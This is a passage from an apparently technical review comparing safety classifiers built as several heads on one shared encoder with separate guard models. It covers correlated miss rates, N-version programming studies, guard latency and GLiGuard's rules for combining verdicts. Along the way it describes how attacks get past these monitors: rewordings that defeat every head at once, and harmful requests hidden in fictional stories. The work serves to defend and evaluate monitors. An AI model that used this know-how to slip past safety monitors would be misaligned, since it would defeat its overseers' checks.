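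An older, smaller study did compare joint and single-task training on text. In *Exploring and Improving Robustness of Multi Task Deep Neural Networks*, Murali (2020) randomly swapped neighbouring letters in pairs of sentences and tested whether networks could still classify how the sentences were related. With two swaps, the joint network was 49.6% accurate on one test, compared with 39.9% for the single-task network, and 62.8% accurate on another, compared with 43.6%. With one swap, it was 15 points better on the second test but 4 points worse on the first. The joint network had trained on additional language datasets, which may explain its advantage. Random typing errors are also much milder than changes chosen to fool a particular network.

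The theorem's numbers do not transfer directly to text. An attacker can change a pixel value by 1/255 but cannot change a word by a tiny amount. Replacing one word changes the representation abruptly, and rewriting a whole prompt can change it greatly. A limit such as 8/255 has no equivalent in text, where the attacker's constraint is that the new prompt must still ask for the harmful thing. This constraint restricts some attacks and gives others more freedom than any image experiment allows.

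The theorem's dependence on correlation probably does carry over, in which case related safety heads would add little robustness. Joad and colleagues' directions for four kinds of content that Gemma 2 9B refuses had an average cosine similarity of about 0.81. If the heads' gradients were equally correlated, the factor for four heads would be 0.93, so a joint attack would be only 7% less effective than an attack on one head, compared with 50% less effective if the four heads were uncorrelated. Depth estimation and segmentation have less in common than two judgments about harm, so image experiments may overstate how much robustness extra safety heads add.

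Safety heads are also much smaller than the task-specific parts of image networks. A linear safety head has one layer, whereas each task in some of Mao and colleagues' Taskonomy networks had eight layers of its own above the shared encoder. A guard model with linear heads therefore shares nearly all of its processing across tasks, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues found that networks that shared more were more vulnerable. They studied images, and their result may depend on the tasks, but it is a reason to expect guard models to be vulnerable too.

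When the heads are specialised, the most relevant experiments are those that attacked a single task. These found that 80% of the larger joint networks were more vulnerable. Experiments that attacked tasks jointly are closer to a system whose heads overlap and which blocks an input when any head flags it. But the average loss can rise sharply while one head still flags the input, so researchers would need to count the inputs that every head misses instead.

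If the encoder is frozen, adding a head doesn't change the robustness of the existing heads and only gives the attacker another head to fool. Joint training could change the robustness of every head, and a developer could measure this by attacking jointly and separately trained versions with equal effort. The developer would have to adapt the attack to each version, or they might mistake gradient masking for robustness.

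## What independence between monitors means, and how much separate models provide

Two monitors fail independently if a miss by one doesn't change the chance that the other misses. The chance that both miss is then the product of their miss rates. Two independent monitors that each miss 10% of harmful inputs would both miss 1% of them, and adding a third like them would reduce that to 0.1%. This reduction is the main safety argument for running separate models instead of several heads on one encoder. In most published tests, however, separately built programs and models fail together much more often than they would if their failures were independent, though few of those tests used safety classifiers.

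### Separate companies, code and training

Independence is a property of a pair of monitors on a particular set of inputs, so it makes little sense to call a single monitor independent. The same two monitors could fail independently on plainly worded requests but almost always fail together on requests in a rare language.

Organisations often check whether monitors were built separately, which is easier than checking whether they make the same mistakes. IEEE 1012, an engineering standard for verifying software, defines independent checkers as those who are technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Ghanem (2026) points out in *Builder, Defender, Breaker* that two companies can meet all three conditions and still fine-tune the same base model or train on the same public text. Their monitors would then probably share blind spots.

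Separate code offers even less protection. A neural network's mistakes come mostly from its trained weights, so rewriting the program that runs a guard model would leave its misses almost unchanged. Training a second model changes the weights, but the benefit depends on what the two training runs have in common. Ghanem lists six things that two AI systems can share: training data, an ancestor model, a training procedure, the surrounding software and prompts, the method of checking, and the standard they check against. A model from a different vendor usually has a different training procedure and sometimes a different ancestor, but much of its training data may be the same.

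Monitors that share only a standard can still miss the same harm. If the list of policies behind HaloGuard's prompt and reply guards leaves out a kind of harm, both models could follow the list perfectly and still let that harm through.

Partial independence can be expressed as a correlation r between the two monitors' misses, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always miss the same inputs. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the joint miss rate of monitors with miss rates p1 and p2 as

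p1p2 + r√(p1(1 − p1)p2(1 − p2)).

If two monitors each miss 10% of the inputs they should flag, and their misses have correlation r, their joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09r. A correlation of 0.11 doubles this rate from 1% to about 2%, and a correlation of 1 raises it to 10%.

Some researchers instead divide the observed joint miss rate by the rate that independence predicts. A result of 1 means independence, and anything higher means shared failure. These ratios are hard to compare between studies because their maximum depends on the monitors' miss rates. The maximum is 10 for two monitors that each miss 10%, and 100 for two that each miss 1%.

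### Inputs that are hard for every monitor

In 1985 Eckhardt and Lee showed why programs should fail together even if their authors never meet. Applied to monitors, their model gives each harmful input x a difficulty θ(x), the chance that a monitor built by a certain process will miss it. If two teams follow that process separately, the chance that both monitors miss x is θ(x)². The joint miss rate is the average of θ² over all harmful inputs, which equals

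p² + the variance of θ,

where p is the average miss rate. A variance cannot be negative, so the joint miss rate is p² only when every input is equally hard.

Suppose two monitors each miss 10% of harmful inputs. If all inputs are equally hard, both monitors miss the same 1% of inputs. Now suppose each monitor has a 2% chance of missing any input in the easier nine tenths and an 82% chance of missing any input in the hardest tenth. Each monitor's average miss rate is still 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.82 = 0.10. But the average of the squared miss rate is 0.9 × 0.0004 + 0.1 × 0.6724 = 0.0676, so both monitors miss the same 6.8% or so of inputs. Nearly all of these joint misses come from the hardest tenth.

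In this example, adding monitors reduces the share of inputs that every monitor misses, but only slowly. That share would be 5.5% with three monitors and 1.4% with ten. If the monitors were independent, all ten would miss the same input only once in ten billion inputs.

A better approach is to build the second monitor by a process that tends to produce errors on different inputs. The joint miss rate is then the product of the monitors' average miss rates plus the covariance between their miss probabilities across inputs, which can be negative. Suppose each monitor misses 82% of the inputs in its own hard tenth and 2% of the rest, and the two hard tenths do not overlap. Both monitors then miss 0.82 × 0.02 = 1.64% of the inputs in each hard tenth and 0.04% of the inputs in the remaining eight tenths. The joint miss rate is 0.36%, lower than the 1% that independence gives. Littlewood and Miller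 showed that this can happen with software when programmers are required to use different methods. Pairs of models with a joint miss rate below the independent rate seem to be rare in practice.

### Failures with a single origin

Reliability engineers often use a simpler model in which a fraction β of each monitor's misses comes from a cause that disables every monitor at once. The remaining misses are independent. For two monitors with miss rate p, the joint miss rate is

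βp + ((1 − β)p)².

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.3, this is 0.03 + 0.07² = 0.0349, or about 3.5%. The table shows results for other values of β, still with p = 0.1.

| β | Two monitors both miss | Three monitors all miss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 1.8% | 1.1% |
| 0.3 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 5.0% |
| 0.9 | 9.0% | 9.0% |

At β = 0.3, adding monitors cannot bring the joint miss rate below 3%. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, by contrast, each new monitor lowers the rate a little, as long as no input is certain to get past it. The shared-cause model suits faults that affect every monitor, such as a text format that none of them can read, but it poorly describes a cause that disables two monitors out of five.

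### Two heads on one encoder

Eckhardt and Lee's model assumes that the monitors come from separate runs of a development process. Two overlapping heads on one encoder don't meet this assumption, because whatever the encoder happened to learn affects both. The model needs another term to account for this shared effect.

Imagine training the same encoder design many times, with different random seeds and samples of data. Each version would find somewhat different texts hard. Assume that, for a given text and a given encoder, two heads have the same chance of missing and do so independently. Their joint miss rate is then

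p² + the variance of average difficulty between texts + the average variance between encoders on the same text.

Separate encoders remove only the last term. In the example with the hard tenth, that term is largest if the encoder alone determines whether a text gets through. Both heads then miss the same texts, so the joint miss rate is 10%. Giving each head its own encoder would lower it to 6.8%, a reduction of 3.2 percentage points out of the 9 that an operator would hope for after multiplying the miss rates. If the same texts are equally hard for different encoders, using separate ones does not lower the joint miss rate.

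The assumption that heads miss independently once the encoder is fixed is optimistic. Heads trained on the same labelled texts can learn the same labelling errors, and their weights may point in similar directions.

In the shared-cause model, β for two heads covers faults in their shared encoder and everything that would also affect separate models. If β were 0.7 for the heads and 0.3 for separate models, the joint miss rates would be 7.1% and 3.5%. Both β values are invented, and no published study appears to have estimated β for safety heads.

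### Why specialised heads are different

Specialised heads each cover a different kind of harm, so they don't back each other up on a single input, even when they run as separate models. If five of them each miss 10% of the harm they cover, 10% of harmful inputs get through whether or not the heads share an encoder.

Sharing an encoder can change how failures spread across categories. Suppose an attacker rewords requests in a way that has a 10% chance of defeating any given category's head. If five heads fail independently, the rewording has a 41% chance of defeating at least one and a 0.001% chance of defeating all five. If they fail only through a shared encoder, it has a 10% chance of defeating all five and otherwise defeats none. The expected number of heads defeated is 0.5 in both cases.

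An attacker who would settle for any category therefore has better odds against the separate models. But with a shared encoder, a single rewording can evade detection in every category, including those the attacker never tested. If someone publishes that rewording, the operator faces a failure of the whole system rather than of one category. Repairing the encoder could also fix every category at once, although it might impair heads that were working well.

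### Programs written by separate authors

Software engineers have tested the independence assumption in N-version programming, where several teams write the same program and the system uses the output that most versions agree on. In 1986 Knight and Leveson had 27 students at two universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. The students worked from the same specification without talking to one another. Every program passed 200 preliminary tests and then ran on a million random cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than independence predicts, and a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry, caused most of these shared failures.

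*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. It used the original specification with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the preliminary tests. At least two of these failed on 429 of the million cases, compared with 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs computed the circle passing through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle enclosing them. This mistake appeared in every language and in programs from several agent systems.

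Majority voting still reduced the average number of failed cases, from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. But one very bad program, which failed 10,469 cases, accounts for more than half of the single-program average, and two better programs can easily outvote it. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 5,452 still failed at least once. Those groups failed about 416 cases on average, and none failed more than 419, so voting did very little to correct the mistake that many programs shared.

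*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Voting among five programs achieved 44% of the reliability gain that independent failures would have given, or 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the prompt or the programming language made much less difference than changing the model.

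Groups from a single model were nevertheless more reliable overall, with 94% of their answers fully correct compared with 91% for mixed groups. This is probably because the strongest models passed the initial screening more often and so supplied more of the single-model groups. A group of accurate programs can be more reliable than a more varied group of weaker ones, even if the accurate programs have similar faults.

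Nogueira and colleagues also found more overlap on edge cases, such as inputs of the largest allowed size. Their overlap score rose from 2.04 to 3.39, but that score grows with the number of tests, and there were about twice as many edge-case tests. As a correlation, the rise is from roughly 0.68 to 0.77. Even this smaller rise is a concern for safety monitors, because attackers look for unusual inputs. Ghanem brings these software experiments together and concludes that diversity helps but falls far short of independence.

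### Models from separate companies

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied language models' answers to multiple-choice questions in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one public leaderboard, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. On another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Coming from the same company was associated with only 2 to 7 points more agreement. More accurate models agreed more on their errors, even after the researchers accounted for company and, where known, architecture.

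This measure does not carry over directly to safety monitors. A monitor that misses a harmful text has always answered "safe", so two monitors that both miss it always agree. For monitors, the important measure is how often both are wrong about the same text. Kim and colleagues' results suggest that models from different companies often go wrong for similar reasons, which would make these shared errors more common.

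Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap itself. Nine models from seven families judged how pairs of sentences were related, and Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the most common answer of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes,

k / (1 + (k − 1)r),

where k is the number of judges and r the average correlation. For nine judges this gives 2.2, and no number of additional judges with the same correlation could take it above 2.6. The expression is the square of the factor for flipping K linear heads at once, with the correlation between errors in place of the cosine between weights.

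All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If their errors were independent, fewer than one such item would be expected. The judges were wrong about 32% of the time on average, so a joint error rate of 5.1% is what about 2.6 independent judges would produce. Kohli used disagreement among the 100 people about each item to account for its difficulty, but this explained only 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. The models may have found the same items hard for reasons that don't apply to people.

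Studies of majority voting can make overlapping monitors look less useful than they are. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model, but at least one model was right on 98.4%. A safety system that blocks when any monitor flags could benefit from this without knowing which model to trust, as an exam-taker would need to, but it would also raise more false alarms.

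Gorbett and colleagues tested whether choosing models from different families reduces the errors that two classifiers make together. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activations of 15 models to judge whether a claim was true, much as a developer might train a safety head on a frozen encoder. Pairing classifiers from different model families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of classifier, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but the share of false claims that both accepted rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

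Joint errors also depend on how accurate each model is, so a less accurate partner can cancel the benefit of a lower correlation. For two monitors that each miss 10%, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would reduce the joint miss rate from 4.2% to 3.3%. Lowering each monitor's miss rate to 8% at the original correlation would also reduce it to 3.3%. An operator choosing a second monitor should therefore not accept a much worse one just because it comes from another company.

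### Shared data and shared encoders

*Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) has the closest comparison to heads on one encoder versus separate models. It uses the ratio of observed to expected joint failures to test what happens when models share components.

One set of experiments used models trained for different tasks, such as predicting employment and health insurance from census records. Some models learned from records of the same people and others from separate samples of the same population. Models that shared records generally, though not always, failed the same people more often. In the example described in detail, error rates were nearly identical with shared and separate records, so a developer who checked only accuracy would not have noticed the difference in shared failures.

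Bommasani and colleagues also trained models to detect earrings and necklaces in photographs of celebrities. Two linear classifiers on one frozen image encoder failed on the same photographs more often than two separately fine-tuned copies of that encoder. This supports the view that a common encoder reduces independence. But two models trained from scratch, which shared no pretrained encoder, failed together the most. The researchers suspect that these models learned quirks of the celebrity photographs, while pretraining on a much larger collection protected the others from this.

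With text, linear classifiers on a frozen encoder again shared more failures than fine-tuned copies did. But each text task had its own dataset, so the researchers could measure only whether the models failed the same gender group, which is weak evidence about joint misses on a single message. The photograph results are better evidence, and they suggest that a developer who replaces one well-trained encoder with several small models trained on the same safety dataset could get more joint misses.

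### Adding monitors to a safety classifier

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) gives detection rates for real safety classifiers. An automated attack altered 100 harmful prompts to get past one classifier, and 49 of them scored below its threshold. Leong then used three other classifiers as monitors on those 49 prompts. Each monitor raised an alarm if the gap between its score and the attacked classifier's score was larger than the gap on 95% of clean inputs.

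| Added monitors | Prompts caught | Detection rate | Rate under independence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard | 37 of 49 | 75.5% | |
| Text-Moderation, the best single monitor | 46 of 49 | 93.9% | |
| Both of these, the best pair | 48 of 49 | 98.0% | 98.5% |
| Both, plus ShieldGemma | 48 of 49 | 98.0% | At least 98.5% |

Of the 49 prompts, Text-Moderation missed 3 and Llama Guard missed 12. If these misses were independent, we would expect both models to miss 3/49 × 12/49 = 1.5% of the prompts, or 0.7 prompts. They missed one prompt in common. This is consistent with independence but also with a fair amount of correlation, because 49 prompts are far too few to distinguish the two. The pair's detection rate on a larger set could plausibly be anywhere from 89% to almost 100%.

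The third monitor caught nothing new and may have added false alarms. Each monitor would flag about 5% of clean inputs, so three together could flag up to 15%. Leong did not adjust the thresholds to keep the total false-alarm rate constant, so part of the gain from the second monitor may also have come from flagging more inputs.

The attack targeted only one classifier, so these results show how well other monitors catch an attacker who ignores them. In a separate test, an attacker with full access to two closely related models ended with both scores below the threshold on 11 of 20 prompts. Leong also found no clear advantage in adding a monitor with a different architecture, but a comparison of four models could easily miss such an advantage.

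*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) reports the most direct measurements, on seven safeguards around a chatbot. It distinguishes three things researchers can mean when they say that two safeguards share a weakness. An attacker may get the same harmful request past each of them with a differently worded prompt. A single prompt may get past both. Or an attacker may defeat the whole system with all its layers running. The formulas for joint misses describe only a single prompt that gets past both.

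The safeguards did not fail independently. Much of the overlap arose because some requests are easier than others to get a chatbot to answer, as Eckhardt and Lee's model would suggest. The remaining overlap was no greater than the researchers could expect from running the same attack twice with no safeguard, so the experiment does not show that any two safeguards share a particular flaw. Combining the individual safeguards' miss rates made the whole system look safer than it was. Most of the safeguards depended on the same chatbot's internal numbers or output, and monitors that read the same source can fail together when an attack changes that source.

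### Counting the attacks a group of models shares

Joint miss rates are measured on a fixed set of inputs, but an attacker can search for new ones. *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure for this case, called systemic adversarial robustness. For a given request and a limit on how much an attacker may change it, the measure is the size of the smallest set of altered versions that together defeat a chosen share of the models, divided by the number of models.

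The value is 1/8 if one altered request defeats all eight models in a group, and 1 if each model needs its own. A group can score low even when most attacks on its members fail, as long as the few that succeed each defeat many models. It can also score high when most attacks succeed, if each defeats only a few models. Finding the smallest set of attacks that defeats every model is too slow for large groups, so the researchers look for an attack that defeats as many models as possible, set those models aside and repeat with the rest. This can overestimate robustness, because a better search might find a smaller set.

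The measure was first tested on classifiers of handwritten digits, and groups with more varied architectures and training scored higher. When 20 varied classifiers then learned from the labels of one teacher model, it took fewer attacks to defeat 85% of them. Each classifier was still about as hard to attack individually as before, so the drop mostly reflects an increase in shared weaknesses.

The researchers then fine-tuned groups of chat models on outputs from DeepSeek-R1 and afterwards on outputs from Claude Opus 4.6. The table shows the average number of altered requests needed to defeat every model in a group.

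| Group | Original models | After DeepSeek-R1 outputs | After Claude Opus 4.6 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight models | 5.41 | 4.07 | 3.82 |
| Six models | 3.26 | 3.07 | 1.73 |

For the six models, the measure fell from 0.54 to 0.29. Some of the decline could reflect weakness in individual models, since a model that answers the original harmful request doesn't need to be attacked. But in another group of ten small models, the robustness of individual models fell by 5% during such training, while the group measure, for defeating 85% of the models, fell by 15%. Individual weakness therefore probably does not explain the whole effect.

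These were chat models, but many guard models also learn from other models' outputs. Mo and colleagues, for instance, had language models relabel their safety data. Two guard models with separate encoders could therefore inherit the same weakness from a common teacher.

The measure counts a model as defeated if any attack in the set works on it, so different attacks can defeat different models. This fits specialised monitors better than overlapping ones. An attacker can use a different rewording for each category when monitors are specialised, but needs a single version that defeats every monitor when they overlap and block on any flag. For specialised monitors, the number of rewordings needed to get past the monitor for every category would show how much their weaknesses overlap. A developer could count these rewordings for a multi-head model and for separate models, using the same attacks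 and effort on both.

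## What sharing an encoder saves, and what a combined verdict gains

Separate encoders can make it rarer for classifiers to miss the same input, but the operator has to pay for each encoder. The savings from sharing one encoder depend mostly on how large it is compared with the heads and on how busy the hardware is.

### The cost formula

Let E be the computation it takes to run the encoder on a text, and H the computation for one head. K separate monitors cost K(E + H). A bundled model runs the encoder once and costs E + KH, so separate monitors cost

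K(E + H) / (E + KH)

times as much. If H is tiny, this ratio is close to K, and four judgments from one model cost about a quarter as much as four monitors. The ratio can never exceed K. For heads of a given size it also stays below 1 + E/H, however many heads the developer adds.

The guard model in *Reflex-Guard* (Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues, 2026) passes the output of a small encoder to one of seven interchangeable classifiers. Timed separately, the encoder took 35.27 milliseconds per prompt and the fastest classifier took 2.32. The table shows how long several judgments would take if each had a classifier that fast.

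| Judgments | Separate monitors | One bundled model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 ms | 38 ms | 1.0 |
| 4 | 150 ms | 45 ms | 3.4 |
| 10 | 376 ms | 58 ms | 6.4 |
| 50 | 1,880 ms | 151 ms | 12.4 |
| Limit | | | 16.2 |

The slowest classifier, a large collection of decision trees, took about 132 ms. Bundling four such classifiers into one model would cut the total time only from 668 to 562 ms.

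Heads in neural guard models are usually small. In SecuPi's *G2-Guard (ONNX)*, a converted copy of GLiGuard, the output module has about 1.2 million of the model's 0.3 billion parameters, or 0.4%. For a model like this, the saving is very close to K-fold.

The formula assumes that each separate monitor needs an encoder as large as the bundled one, which may not be true. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) found in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* that their cheapest fine-tuned transformer guard cost 45 times as much per request as a simple classifier that uses word frequencies. Adding that classifier as a second monitor would therefore raise the cost by about 2%. A classifier that reuses numbers the chatbot has already computed also adds little time, about 4 ms in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*. But every word-frequency classifier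 that Majhi and colleagues tried had an F1 score below 0.43 on jailbreaks from unfamiliar sources, so it would be a poor backup against new attacks.

### Computation and delay

Four monitors use four times the computation of one, but an operator with enough hardware can run them in parallel, so the user waits only for the slowest.

That wait is still somewhat longer than for one model. With the fastest classifier, Ahmed and colleagues measured a median delay of about 42 ms for the whole system, but the slowest 1% of requests took 285 ms or more. If four such monitors run in parallel and their delays are independent, the chance that at least one takes 285 ms or more is 1 − 0.99⁴, or 3.9%. The system can block a prompt as soon as one monitor flags it, but it needs all four results before letting a prompt through. Since most prompts are harmless, most users would wait for the slowest monitor.

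Even on a single GPU, running four small models may take much less than four times as long as running one. Zaratiana and colleagues report that GLiGuard handles 34 texts a second one at a time and 133 a second in batches of four. A batch of four therefore takes about 30 ms, almost the same as a single text, so most of the GPU is idle when it processes one text. Four different models running side by side could probably use some of that spare capacity.

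At high traffic, GPUs have no spare capacity, so sharing an encoder reduces the number needed. GLiGuard processes 253 texts a second in batches of 16. At that rate, an operator with 1,000 requests a second would need four GPUs for one bundled model and sixteen for four separate copies. The 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard processed 19 texts a second in the same test, so it would need 53 GPUs. An operator who can afford to run one large guard model can therefore afford to run several small separate ones.

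### How GLiGuard makes several judgments in one pass

With GLiGuard, the operator writes the tasks into the input instead of relying on a fixed head for each judgment. The input lists each task by name, such as "prompt safety classification", followed by the labels the model may choose from. The text to be checked comes after this list. One kind of marker precedes each task name, another precedes each label, and a separator divides the list from the text.

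The encoder processes this whole sequence at once, and each token can use information from every other. The vector of 768 numbers at each label's marker therefore depends on both the label and the text. One small network, shared by all labels, turns each vector into a score.

For tasks with exactly one right answer, such as safe or unsafe, the model converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1 and picks the label with the highest. For the 14 categories of harm and 11 jailbreak strategies, it gives each label a separate probability and reports every label at 0.5 or above, or the most likely one if none reaches 0.5. Both lists also include a "benign" label.

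In training, the loss for a single-answer task is −log p, where p is the probability of the right label. For the other tasks, the loss is the sum of the cross-entropy losses for each label. The total loss is the unweighted sum over all tasks, plus a term that discourages overconfidence. As written, this gives the tasks very unequal influence. Early in training, when every probability is near one half, a safety judgment contributes about 0.69, while the harm task with its 15 labels contributes about 10.4. Zaratiana and colleagues trained no single-task versions for comparison, so it is unknown whether this imbalance causes interference.

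The design makes it easy to request fewer judgments, but the judgments can still affect one another. Every label's vector can draw on the whole list, so adding the jailbreak task may change the safety score for the same text, even with the same weights. The developers prepared the model for this by randomly dropping 15% of labels and 5% of tasks during training. They do not report how much the scores still change.

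GLiGuard is accurate for its size. Its F1 averages 87.7 on five sets of prompts, and the best of six larger guards, a 7-billion-parameter model, averages 89.4. On four sets of replies, GLiGuard averages 82.7, second to the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard at 84.1. But the gaps on individual sets can be much larger. On XSTest replies, GLiGuard scores 74.3 and WildGuard 94.7.

### Where the speed comes from

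The headline claim for GLiGuard is that it is about 16 times faster than a much larger guard model. Zaratiana and colleagues timed four models on the same GPU, one text at a time. The second row of the table is a calculation that assumes four separate models of GLiGuard's size run one after another.

| Model | Parameters | Output | 64 tokens | 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLiGuard | 0.3 billion | Scores | 26 ms | 73 ms |
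| Four GLiGuards in turn | 1.2 billion | Scores | 104 ms | 292 ms |
| ShieldGemma | 27 billion | One word | 85 ms | 314 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 4 billion | Labels as text | 421 ms | 454 ms |
| Qwen3Guard | 8 billion | Labels as text | 426 ms | 486 ms |

Splitting GLiGuard into four models and running them in turn would take four times as long, as the formula predicts. On short texts, that would give up 78 of the 400 milliseconds GLiGuard saves. Running the four in parallel would give up almost nothing. GLiGuard is faster than Qwen3Guard because it is smaller and generates no text. Bundling cannot explain the gap, because Qwen3Guard also makes several judgments in one run.

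Of these two, writing seems to add more delay. ShieldGemma is more than three times the size of the larger Qwen3Guard but takes a fifth of the time on short texts, because it writes only one word. Halving Qwen3Guard's size saves almost no time. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) reports the same pattern among guards with 8 billion parameters, which took 111 ms to generate about 4 tokens, 342 ms for 13 and 4,408 ms for 289. These results support Zaratiana and colleagues' argument, when they announced GLiGuard, that a generative guard gets slower as operators ask it for more judgments.

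A generative guard can also be fast. *Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes a guard that Uber uses to keep its AI agents to their intended jobs. The model has 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, and it answers with a single token, allow or block. About 93% of its input is the same instructions every time, so the system stores and reuses the results of processing them. The median delay was 19 to 25 ms, about the same as GLiGuard's, though probably on different hardware.

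Published timings also depend heavily on the software that runs the model. *GLiNER Guard* (Minko, Sadiekh and Kokuykin, 2026) reports 744 ms for WildGuard and 51 ms for another guard of about the same size. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* gives 50 to 90 ms for a group of guards that includes WildGuard. Zaratiana and colleagues ran the large guards with a general-purpose library, so Qwen3Guard might narrow the gap considerably if run on well-tuned software.

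### Letting one output override another

Bundling could also improve accuracy if one output catches what another misses. Zaratiana and colleagues tested this by changing only the rule for combining the model's outputs. Under the simplest rule, the safety output alone decides. Under the others, the system also flags a prompt if the harm output or the jailbreak output gives any label except "benign". The table shows F1 for each rule.

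| Test set | Safety output only | Safety or harm | Safety or jailbreak | Any of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI set | 73.0 | 69.0 | 70.3 | 66.9 |
| Aegis 2.0 | 85.7 | 85.2 | 84.5 | 84.4 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 93.4 | 97.7 | 95.6 | 98.7 |
| HarmBench | 95.8 | 99.0 | 98.5 | 99.3 |
| WildGuard's test set | 87.4 | 87.5 | 87.3 | 87.4 |
| Average | 87.0 | 87.7 | 87.2 | 87.3 |

The HarmBench result shows that two outputs of one encoder can make different mistakes. HarmBench contains only harmful prompts, so there can be no false alarms, and an F1 of 95.8 means the safety output missed about 8% of the prompts. Adding the harm output reduced this to about 2%, so the harm output caught roughly three quarters of the prompts that the safety output missed.

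This is a little surprising, because both outputs learned from the same human labels of safe and unsafe. The developers had GPT-4.1 assign a category of harm only to examples that people had labelled unsafe, and everything labelled safe automatically became "benign". Some of the outputs' mistakes still differ, perhaps because detecting fourteen specific harms relies on different features from detecting harm in general.

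The paper does not give the harm output's own miss rate, so we can't tell how close the two outputs' misses are to being independent. If the harm output also missed 8%, independent outputs would both miss about 0.6%, a third of the actual figure.

The higher average is weaker evidence that the combined verdict is better. Adding outputs to this rule can only add flags, so it cannot increase misses, and any fall in F1 must come from false alarms. On the OpenAI set, the drop in F1 from 73.0 to 69.0 implies at least 16 new false alarms for every 100 harmful texts that the safety output had caught. SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench consist of harmful prompts, so false alarms cannot occur on them. On the other three sets, average F1 falls from 82.0 with the safety output alone to 80.6 with the harm output added and 79.6 with all three.

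Lowering the safety output's threshold would also have caught more harmful prompts and raised more false alarms. Zaratiana and colleagues kept the threshold at 0.5, so their test does not show whether the harm output offers a better trade-off than a lower threshold would. Pal and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when they added a list of forbidden requests to their guard's list of allowed ones. The guard then approved 2.0% of the messages it should have blocked, down from 4.7%, but blocked 8.2% of legitimate ones, up from 3.6%.

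People who deploy GLiGuard can easily end up using a different rule from the one behind the published scores. The main results use the safety and harm outputs. The instructions that Zaratiana and colleagues released with the code add the jailbreak output and lower the threshold for harm and jailbreak labels to 0.4. Mozilla.ai's wrapper for GLiGuard uses the safety and jailbreak outputs but not harm. With that rule, Mozilla.ai measured false-alarm rates of 18% on XSTest and 68% on OR-Bench, a similar benchmark.

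GLiGuard has a rule for replies that works in the other direction. If the refusal output classifies a reply as a refusal, the system treats it as safe, regardless of the safety output. This prevents false alarms on refusals that mention a dangerous topic. But a single mistake by the refusal output can cancel a correct flag, for example on a reply that opens with an apology and then gives the harmful instructions anyway. The paper's tests of its rules do not cover this one.

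These results don't show how well the combined verdict would withstand a deliberate attack, because nobody wrote the benchmark prompts to defeat GLiGuard. An attacker who knew the rule would search for wordings that every output misses. The harm output could catch three quarters of the safety output's misses on ordinary prompts and still catch none of the prompts found by such a search. When Zaratiana and colleagues looked through GLiGuard's errors, they found that it had passed harmful requests as safe when they were placed inside elaborate fictional stories. Both outputs in the default rule must have missed these requests, and such stories are a common way to attack chatbots.

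Separate models would not necessarily do better. Majhi and colleagues report a 23% overlap between the errors of a word-frequency classifier and a small neural network on familiar jailbreaks, and conclude that the two fail on largely different inputs, but that overlap is well above chance. The neural network's F1 of 0.96 implies that it was wrong on only about 4% of the texts. If the errors were independent, it would also have been wrong on about 4% of the texts that the other classifier got wrong.

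### Updating one judgment without disturbing the rest

An operator has to weigh the savings in computation against the work of keeping a bundled model up to date. Suppose the developer retrains the model to catch new jailbreaks. If the training changes the encoder, the self-harm head receives different inputs, even though nobody meant to change that head, and its threshold may then be too high or too low.

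This multiplies the number of tests. Suppose each of four judgments needs three updates a year. With separate monitors, the developer tests only the updated monitor each time, for a total of 12 tests a year. With a bundled model, the developer has to test all four judgments after each of the 12 updates, for a total of 48. Releasing the updates together three times a year reduces the total to 12, but an urgent fix for one judgment then has to wait for the others. Freezing the encoder and retraining only one head also avoids the extra tests, but makes the model somewhat less accurate. GLiGuard's developers cannot retrain a single head, because all its labels use the same scoring network.

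Minko and colleagues measured such side effects. Their largest model, GLiNER Guard Omni, and GLiGuard both come from GLiNER2, a general text classifier. Training Omni for safety and for detecting personal data lowered its accuracy from 86% to 74% at classifying the sentiment of film reviews, and from 70% to 59% at classifying the intent of bank customers' questions. Neither task was in the new training data. A developer who retrained a guard model on jailbreaks alone might see a similar decline in self-harm detection. Including examples for every judgment in each retraining should reduce the risk.

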